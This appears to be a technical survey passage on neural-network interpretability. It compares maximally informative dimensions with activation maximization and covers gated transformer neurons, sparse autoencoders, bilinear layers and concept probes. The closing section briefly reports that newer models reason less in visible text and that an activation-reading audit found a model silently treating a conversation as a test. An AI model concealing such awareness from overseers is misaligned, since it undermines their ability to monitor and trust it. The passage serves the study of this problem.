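| Generated images, a million of which turn the unit on | 1,000,000 | 0.0015 (3°) | 0.014 (10°) |

The training set is therefore too small for a selective unit, even with one direction. A million events would be enough, but collecting them takes 20 million images if the unit turns on for 5% of images. More directions make the task harder. If the error grows in proportion to the number of directions, 20 directions and a million events give an error of 0.03 by the rule, or about 0.28 after multiplying by nine.

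The rule assumes random spikes, so it may overestimate the data needed for a noiseless unit. But 20 directions have 61,440 weights and each activation gives only one equation, so 50,000 photographs would generally not be enough to determine the directions. A gradient gives 3,072 numbers, so fewer photographs are needed when gradients are available.

### Generated images and their bias

A generative model can supply as many images as the search needs. *The Deep Bootstrap Framework* (2020) describes CIFAR-5m, a set of 6 million images from a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10. Diffusion models make images by gradually removing noise. A unit that responds to 5% of these images would provide 300,000 events, 120 times as many as the original training set would provide at the same response rate.

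The generated images are similar to the real ones but not equivalent. One network trained on 50,000 real images had an error rate of 3.2% on real test images and 9.1% on generated ones. Some of that gap probably comes from ambiguous or mislabelled generated images, since the same kind of network trained on generated images still got 9.7% of them wrong. This second network did slightly better on real images, with an error rate of 8.8%.

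Hidden units also respond differently to real and generated images. In *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?*, Sen Sarma, Hitzler and Vasserman (2026) compared photographs of scenes with generated versions containing the same objects. They measured the 64 units in the last hidden layer of a scene classifier. For units whose identified concept matched an object in the scene, the real photograph gave the higher activation in 66% of comparisons when the generator worked from a text description, and in 74% when it started from the photograph itself.

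Sen Sarma and colleagues found a much larger difference, up to 96%, for units that responded strongly to the real photograph. That figure overstates the effect, because almost any second image looks weak when cases are chosen for the photograph's unusually high activation. The smaller figures don't have this problem, and they suggest that a threshold chosen on photographs would yield fewer events from generated images.

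This bias should not change the relevant subspace that MID finds, as long as the search allows enough directions and the images vary along all of them. The unit's activation for each generated image is still a correct measurement, and the generator only changes how often each kind of image appears. Rajan and Bialek's simulated complex cell, for example, needed two vectors with either random stimuli or natural scenes. If the search allows too few directions, though, the generator's bias can determine which ones it finds first.

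A simple safeguard is to search with generated images and then score the directions found on real ones. Scoring a fixed direction needs only a one-dimensional histogram, so a few thousand photographs may be enough. This check can't reveal features missing from both sets of images. A generative model trained on 50,000 photographs is unlikely to produce anything very different from them, such as a cross that someone has hidden in a different training set.

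### Images that maximize the activation

Interpretability researchers more often look for the images a unit prefers. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) describes the standard procedure, which starts from some image x and repeatedly applies

x ← x + η ∇a(x),

where η is a small step size. Each step changes the pixels in the direction that raises the activation fastest. Without further constraints, the result is usually an unrecognizable high-frequency pattern, so researchers add a penalty for unnatural images. Another option is MACO, which *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses. It fixes how strongly each spatial frequency appears in the image and adjusts only how the frequencies line up.

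A single image is misleading for a unit that responds to several kinds of object. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, therefore started the procedure from several different images. For a hidden unit, they took the 1,000 images that excited it most out of 50,000, grouped them by how the network represents them, and averaged 15 images from the centre of each group to make a starting image.

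The starting image often determined the result. For the output unit for "grocery store", Nguyen and colleagues obtained rows of produce from one starting image and a shopfront from another. Units in the first two layers had no noticeably different facets, and the variety increased from the third layer on. One unit in the sixth layer responded to turtles, scuba divers, whales and sharks, and they could not tell whether these were one concept ("something underwater") or several. They also had to set the number of groups by hand. Very different starting images sometimes led to the same result. For example, a photocopier and a truck both turned into a yellow dog.

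More recent methods change the search or the source of images. *DEXTER* (2025) searches for a text prompt that makes a diffusion model generate an image that excites the unit. *DUNE* (2026) collects the image regions that activate a unit most strongly and uses them to separate its concepts. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026), which studies a diffusion model rather than a classifier, shows what can happen without such a separation. Maximizing one channel produced a jumble of eyes, noses, paws and feathers, with an activation of 14.3 compared with the channel's normal range of 3 to 5.

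Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, explain these failures in terms of probability distributions. Maximization finds an extreme image, which may be nothing like the images that usually excite the unit. Picking the top images from a data set depends on the cut-off and on a finite collection, and text prompts miss features that are hard to put into words. Their alternative draws images from

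q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(β a(x)),

where p is the distribution of natural images and β sets how strongly the method favours high activations. They tested it on 100 features of a vision model called DINOv3, using features from a type of sparse autoencoder instead of single units. Four human raters scored how clearly each set of images showed a shared concept, on a scale from 1 to 4. The new method averaged 2.92, compared with 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for a prompt-based method. The scores measure clarity, and a clear set of images can still be an incomplete account of the feature.

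Replacing the exponential with a sharp cut-off makes q the distribution of inputs given an event, which MID compares with the distribution of all inputs. The exponential could also serve as a weight in a MID search. It is positive even for negative activations and always increases with the activation, so it keeps every relevant direction.

### What subspaces and preferred images each leave out

If a single rectified unit is applied directly to the pixels, maximizing its activation recovers its weight vector, because its gradient is the same wherever the unit is active. MID is meant to find the same direction.

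A unit's preferred image and its informative subspace differ when an input direction suppresses the unit. Suppose the activation is max(0, s1 − s2²). The best image has a large s1 and an s2 of zero, so it doesn't show the second direction. A two-dimensional subspace includes s2, and a plot of the activation over the plane shows that moving away from zero either way along s2 lowers the activation. Unlike a gallery of preferred images, the subspace also identifies changes that the unit ignores, and its information score measures how much of the unit's behaviour the description covers.

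Preferred images are better than directions at showing people what a deep unit responds to. A unit that responds to dogs in any position may need hundreds of directions to describe it, and none of them has to look like a dog. Four pictures of dogs show immediately what it responds to. Maximization also doesn't require choosing how many directions to allow, and the network's response to the finished image confirms that the image excites the unit.

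Kim and Schwab suggested that their method could offer a principled way to visualize a unit's facets. A unit can have more or fewer facets than relevant directions, so counting directions would not be enough. For example, a unit that responds to s1² has one relevant direction but two kinds of preferred image, one the negative of the other. The bar detector with 30 relevant directions has what most people would call one facet. To find facets, one could project the images that excite a unit onto its relevant subspace and look for separate clusters there. This would group the images only by properties that affect the unit, whereas Nguyen and colleagues grouped them by the responses of a whole layer.

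## A neuron inside a language model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each token position has a vector called the residual stream. The vector starts as a fixed list of numbers for that token, and every layer adds something to it. Attention layers add information from other positions, while feed-forward layers work on each position separately. A language-model neuron is a hidden unit in a feed-forward layer. Its immediate input is the residual stream at one position, after a rescaling step called normalization. In Llama-3.1-8B, this input has 4,096 numbers.

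### One direction or two

Let z be the normalized vector. A plain unit, the kind in older models such as GPT-2, computes

a = φ(w·z + b),

where φ is a fixed function such as the rectifier. It has one relevant direction, w.

Most newer models use gated units, which have two weight vectors for their input. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe the common SwiGLU version:

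a = Swish(g·z) × (u·z), with Swish(t) = t / (1 + e^(−t)).

Swish is a smooth version of a rectifier. It is close to t when t is large and positive, and close to 0 when t is large and negative, with a minimum of about −0.28 in between. If g·z is 4 and u·z is 3, the activation is 11.8. If g·z is −4 instead, the gate is nearly closed, so the activation is only −0.2. The relevant subspace is the plane spanned by g and u, or a line if the two are parallel.

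Anyone with the model's weights can look these vectors up, so a MID search on z could only confirm them approximately. A search for too few directions would also give a misleading answer. For example, if g and u are perpendicular with length 1 and the inputs are standard Gaussian, the average input weighted by activation points along u. It has no component along g, because changing the sign of u·z also changes the sign of the activation, so the contributions along g cancel. The projection onto u explains 12% of the activation's variance, and the projection onto g explains none. The best single direction lies about halfway between g and u and explains just under half of the variance.

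That halfway direction may be meaningful. Gerstner and Schütze found that, in the weights of 12 models, g and u are nearly perpendicular in most units. They argue that in many units the two vectors detect the same concept in different ways, which they call double checking. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but each has a cosine of 0.71 with (1, 1). A unit with these weights responds strongly and positively only when both projections are positive, which is a quarter of the plane instead of half. In OLMo-7B, both vectors of one unit match the prediction that the next word is "well". The unit's strongest positive activation in a sample of 20 million tokens was on the word "Oh", just before "well".

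The near-perpendicular weights are weak evidence for double checking on their own. Two random vectors in the 3,072 dimensions of Llama-3.2-3B have a typical cosine of only 0.018, so g and u could be nearly perpendicular without training making them so. The main evidence for double checking is individual examples like the "well" unit. Gerstner and Schütze chose these examples from the last layers, partly because they expected them to be interpretable.

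The main comparison was between the directions a unit reads and the direction it adds to the residual stream when it activates. In about 25% of the units in Llama-3.2-3B, and as many as half in some early-middle layers, the output direction had an absolute cosine above 0.5 with g or u. MID can't show this relationship because it finds only input directions.

### Normalization and the length of the input

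The description in terms of one or two directions is exact for z, but not for the residual stream x before normalization. Normalization divides x by its length:

z = √d × x/‖x‖,

where d is the number of dimensions. Real models also multiply each coordinate by a learned constant, and some subtract the mean first, but neither changes the argument. A plain unit's activation is then

a = φ(√d × w·x/‖x‖ + b).

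Doubling x doesn't change this activation, but moving x at right angles to w can. If w = (1, 0), the inputs (3, 0) and (3, 4) both have a projection of 3 onto w, but their lengths are 3 and 5, so w·x/‖x‖ is 1 for the first and 0.6 for the second.

The gradient shows how far the problem extends:

∇a = φ′ × (√d/‖x‖) × [w − (w·x) x/‖x‖²].

The last term points along x itself. Since x varies across inputs, the gradients together span the whole input space, and no smaller flat subspace determines the activation exactly. A single curved coordinate, w·x/‖x‖, does. Curved coordinates also suited the Hodgkin–Huxley neuron, but Agüera y Arcas and colleagues had to estimate them because, unlike here, the formula wasn't known.

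If all 4,096 coordinates varied independently and by the same amount, the length of x would vary by only about 1%, and w would be an excellent approximation. But residual streams often have a few coordinates far larger than the rest. Suppose one coordinate is 100 and each of the others is 1 or −1, so the length is about 119. If the large coordinate falls to 1, the length drops to 64 and every other coordinate of z becomes 1.85 times as large. Even if w gives the large coordinate no weight, the activation of a rectified unit with no bias rises by the same factor. In a gated unit with an open gate, both projections grow, so the activation rises by a factor of about 3.4.

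Using z as the input avoids the problem when studying how a unit responds to its direct input. The problem returns when the input is an earlier residual stream, because several normalization steps lie between that stream and the unit.

### Which directions matter on real text

A unit's weights show which directions it can respond to, but not how much each direction matters for ordinary text. For example, suppose a gated unit's gate is always open, and g·z has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1. If u·z is independent of g·z and has a mean of 0, then u·z explains 99% of the activation's variance. On a different set of documents, where g·z varies around 0, u·z explains only 12%. The scores described earlier for noiseless units can measure this, using activations from real text.

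Plenty of text is available. Goodfire, a company that studies the inside of AI models, examined units in the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) compared their strongest activations with those in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Finding one direction in 4,096 dimensions with an overlap of 0.99 takes about 1.8 million events by the rule of thumb for photographs, including the ninefold correction. A unit that exceeds its threshold on 1% of tokens would produce that many events in about 184 million tokens, less than 2% of that collection.

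More text of the same kind doesn't help with unusual inputs. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to Goodfire's work, points out that one of the original reasons for reverse-engineering language models was to anticipate problems in unexpected situations. A direction that explains almost none of the variance on ordinary text may matter a great deal in those situations.

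### Directions at an earlier layer

A search is more useful for finding what a unit responds to several layers earlier. For a unit in layer 20, the residual stream at layer 10 is part of the later stream, because the layers in between only add to it:

w·x₂₀ = w·x₁₀ + w·(everything that layers 10 to 19 add).

The earlier stream therefore affects the unit directly along w, apart from the rescaling. It also affects the unit through the added terms, which depend on x₁₀ in complicated ways, so the unit also responds to directions in x₁₀ that don't appear in its own weights.

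Software can compute the gradient of the activation with respect to x₁₀, but combining gradients from many inputs is difficult. Anthropic's Jacobian lens, a tool for reading out concepts from intermediate layers, averages gradients over many token positions. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that very noisy gradients at some positions corrupt the average. Their improved version groups similar activations, fits a separate matrix of derivatives to each group, and combines the matrices with learned weights. In practice, the weights mostly discard the groups that give poor results. They describe the work as preliminary.

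The gradient outer product is more sensitive to such positions because it squares the gradients before averaging them. Suppose 99 gradients have length 1 and point in the same direction, while one gradient of length 20 is perpendicular to them. The plain average is only 11 degrees from the common direction. In the outer product, the common direction has an eigenvalue of 0.99 and the outlier's direction has an eigenvalue of 4, so the leading eigenvector points along the outlier. Scoring projections by how well they predict the activation reduces this risk, for the same reason as in the sine example.

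### Tokens, attention and large coordinates

Using the text itself as the input creates a stranger problem, because a single direction can then account for any possible response. Each token in a vocabulary of 50,000 is represented as a list of 50,000 numbers, with a single 1 and zeros everywhere else. Its projection onto a direction v is the weight that v gives to that token. If every token has a different weight, the projection identifies the token and therefore accounts for any response to it. For longer texts, the weights can be chosen so that each token acts like one digit of a very long number, which gives every sequence of 100 tokens its own projection.

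The definition of the relevant subspace therefore makes K at most 1 for every unit, however complicated its behaviour. All of that complexity is in the nonlinearity, which is a lookup table with about 10^470 entries. With discrete inputs, a low-dimensional description is informative only if the nonlinearity is simple, for example because the search uses wide bins.

The vectors at the start of the residual stream are easier to work with than the raw tokens, because tokens with similar uses tend to have similar vectors. But only 50,000 points in the 4,096-dimensional space correspond to tokens. A gradient measures the effect of changing one of these vectors slightly, and no text produces that change.

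Attention lets a unit's response depend on other positions. For a unit at the end of a 100-token passage, the residual streams at an earlier layer contain 409,600 numbers. Which positions affect the unit also depends on their contents. For example, a unit might receive the value of w·x from whichever position has the largest k·x, where k is another direction. This rule is simple, but the response depends on two projections at each of 100 positions, or 200 directions in all. Holding all but one position fixed makes the problem much smaller, although the answer then applies only to that passage.

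Coordinates with large variance can also hinder a search that starts from a random direction. Suppose one of 4,096 independent coordinates has a standard deviation of 100 and the rest have a standard deviation of 1. A typical random direction gives the large coordinate a weight of 1/64, so that coordinate supplies 71% of the projection's variance. Most candidate directions therefore produce projections that depend mainly on the same coordinate, and their scores are similar. Rescaling the coordinates to equal variance before the search, then converting the result back, avoids this problem without changing which direction has the highest score.

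### One direction can cover several topics

A unit's direction may not correspond to a single concept, even if we know the direction exactly. For example, a unit's w could have a component of 0.3 along each of 11 topic vectors that are all at right angles to one another. Since w has length 1, the squares of these components can add up to at most 1, and here they add up to 0.99. If z points along any one of the topics, w·z is 64 × 0.3, or about 19. For a random vector of the same length, it is typically about 1. The unit responds strongly to 11 topics that have nothing in common except their projection onto w. MID would correctly return w, but this would not separate the topics.

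*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a gated unit in Llama-3.1-8B that promotes "John" as the next word in two unrelated contexts, text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and questions about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the texts that activate the unit doesn't mention John. This suggests that looking only at the topics of the inputs can make a unit's behavior seem less coherent than it is.

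Researchers disagree about how common real mixtures are. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) reports that most units in early layers respond to sets of short word sequences, and that the majority respond to a large number of them. More recent work is more optimistic:

- Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of "poles" have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A pole is the positive or negative side of a unit's activation.
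- Tigges and colleagues grouped each unit's strong activations by the role they play in the model's computation. Most units had only one group, or one that mattered far more than the others.
- Shone and Dunlap found that a unit adds two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

These results measure different things. A unit that promotes one concept in some texts and an unrelated one in others would not count against the 1% figure. Cammarata's estimate depends on what counts as one function and on how many weak activations to include. One of his examples is a unit that responded first to "iy", then to "diy" and eventually to "do it yourself" as training progressed. Whether that is one concept or several is partly a matter of taste.

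Leaving out weak activations is easier to justify for this purpose. When Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations at each step, the model's training loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. Given written descriptions of the units, another model also predicted with 95% accuracy whether a unit would activate on a passage. But it only had to distinguish activating passages from random text, which is easier than distinguishing them from near misses.

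### Sparse autoencoder latents

Sparse autoencoders offer another way to split a direction into topics. Each entry in the autoencoder's longer list of features is called a latent, and in the simplest design it is itself a plain unit:

h_i = max(0, e_i·x + c_i).

The weights e_i give its input direction, so MID has nothing to add here either. Each latent also has an output vector d_i. The autoencoder approximates x by adding up these vectors, each multiplied by its latent's activation. Leaving out a constant, the projection that a unit reads becomes

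w·x = Σ h_i (w·d_i) + w·error.

This turns one number into a list of contributions. For the unit with 11 topics, an ideal autoencoder would have a latent for each topic, and the list would show which topic the unit was responding to in a given text.

The error term can be large. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a model usually lowered its performance to that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Unlike MID, autoencoders are trained to rebuild the whole vector, so a feature they find may have no effect on the unit in question.

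#### Reading quadratic responses from the weights

One type of layer makes the link between input directions and latents exact. A bilinear unit is a gated unit without the Swish function, so it computes the product (g·x)(u·x). Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, write this product as xᵀQx, where

Q = ½(guᵀ + ugᵀ).

This is the "stimulus energy" that Rajan and Bialek estimated from spikes, but here we can compute Q directly from the weights. If g and u are unit vectors separated by an angle θ, the nonzero eigenvalues are ½(cos θ + 1) and ½(cos θ − 1), with eigenvectors along g + u and g − u. When g and u are perpendicular, this is the identity that turns a product of two projections into a difference of two squares.

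The method is more useful for combinations of units. For any output direction, such as the input direction of a latent that takes the layer's output as input, the method uses a weighted sum of all the units' Q matrices. The eigenvectors of this sum are the input directions that matter. The activation before any rectifier is the sum of the input's squared projections onto these eigenvectors, each multiplied by the corresponding eigenvalue.

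Pearce and colleagues describe a latent in a small model trained on simple stories. It turns on at words such as "not" and helps reverse the sentiment of the next word. It needs two things at once, a negation and an existing prediction of words with one particular sentiment. Its Q matrix has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. If the sentiment contributes p to both projections, the two squares nearly cancel. A negation that adds q to one projection and subtracts q from the other leaves

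(p + q)² − (p − q)² = 4pq,

which is large only if both are present. The two eigenvectors alone gave a correlation of 0.66 with the latent's true activation, and 0.76 when counting only the cases where it was on.

Pearce and colleagues chose that example by hand, but they also checked latents from three language models with 6 to 16 layers. For most latents, an approximation using two eigenvectors had a correlation above 0.75 with the true activation on inputs that turned the latent on. A correlation of 0.75 leaves about 44% of the variance unexplained, and the fit was generally worse for inactive latents. They report that bilinear layers perform only slightly worse than SwiGLU layers, but SwiGLU units are not exactly quadratic, so the method doesn't apply directly to most existing models.

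### Concept directions from labelled prompts

Researchers often start from a concept, such as whether an answer is false, and look for the direction that represents it. They collect prompts with and without the concept, record the residual stream, and compare. The simplest method, difference in means, subtracts the average vector without the concept from the average vector with it. If we call each prompt that contains the concept a "spike", this is exactly the spike-triggered average apart from its length:

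mean with concept − mean of all = (1 − p) × (mean with concept − mean without),

where p is the fraction of prompts that contain the concept. Predicting the label by linear regression corresponds to the spike-triggered average after correction for the covariance. Both therefore have the same weakness with non-Gaussian inputs as their counterparts in neuroscience. No study from 2026 appears to have applied MID itself to a language model, even though labelled prompts provide the discrete events that it needs.

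In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) used the gradient outer product instead. At each layer, they trained a recursive feature machine to predict the label from the residual stream at the last token. This probe can learn curved boundaries. They used the leading eigenvectors of the outer product of its gradients as concept directions.

These gradients come from the probe, so they show which changes to the residual stream would alter the probe's prediction. The language model itself might not use those directions. Beaglehole and colleagues therefore also added the directions to the residual stream while the model was generating text, a technique called steering. This moved the output towards the chosen concept, such as Shakespearean English, which is better evidence that the direction affects the model.

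The table shows how accurately different probes identified hallucinations (invented or false statements) using the best single layer of Llama-3.1-8B. In the right-hand column, the directions came from question answering, but the test covered hallucinations in general.

| Probe | Question answering | General hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive feature machine | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Linear regression | 92.0% | 78.6% |
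| Logistic regression | 92.8% | 71.0% |

The more flexible probe had no advantage on the original task, but its directions transferred better. Combining all the layers raised its accuracy on question answering to 93.8%, compared with 92.9% for linear regression. When asked to judge the answers directly, OpenAI's GPT-4o was right 65.2% of the time.

*Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) includes this method among five ways to extract a concept direction, alongside difference in means and both kinds of regression. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) uses only the top eigenvector of the probe's outer product. An eigenvector's sign is arbitrary, so the method chooses the sign that makes the projection correlate positively with the label.

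Keeping one eigenvector makes steering simple, but it discards information if the concept depends on several directions. Researchers could use MID to check for this by projecting new labelled prompts onto one direction, then onto two, and measuring whether the second adds any information about the concept.

### Describing activations in words

Some of the largest interpretability teams have moved away from explaining models piece by piece. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes this change at Google DeepMind. Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced that it too was giving priority to work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason for the change is that newer models are better at solving tasks without writing out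 their reasoning. Reading what a model writes may therefore catch fewer problems, which makes it more urgent to inspect activations directly.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model. One describes a residual-stream vector in text, and the other tries to rebuild the vector from that description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes treated a conversation as a test without saying so.

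A written description can convey far more than a list of 4,096 weights. But like an autoencoder's features, it covers whatever helps rebuild the whole vector, not just what determines one unit's response. The training doesn't directly require the descriptions to be faithful, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods.
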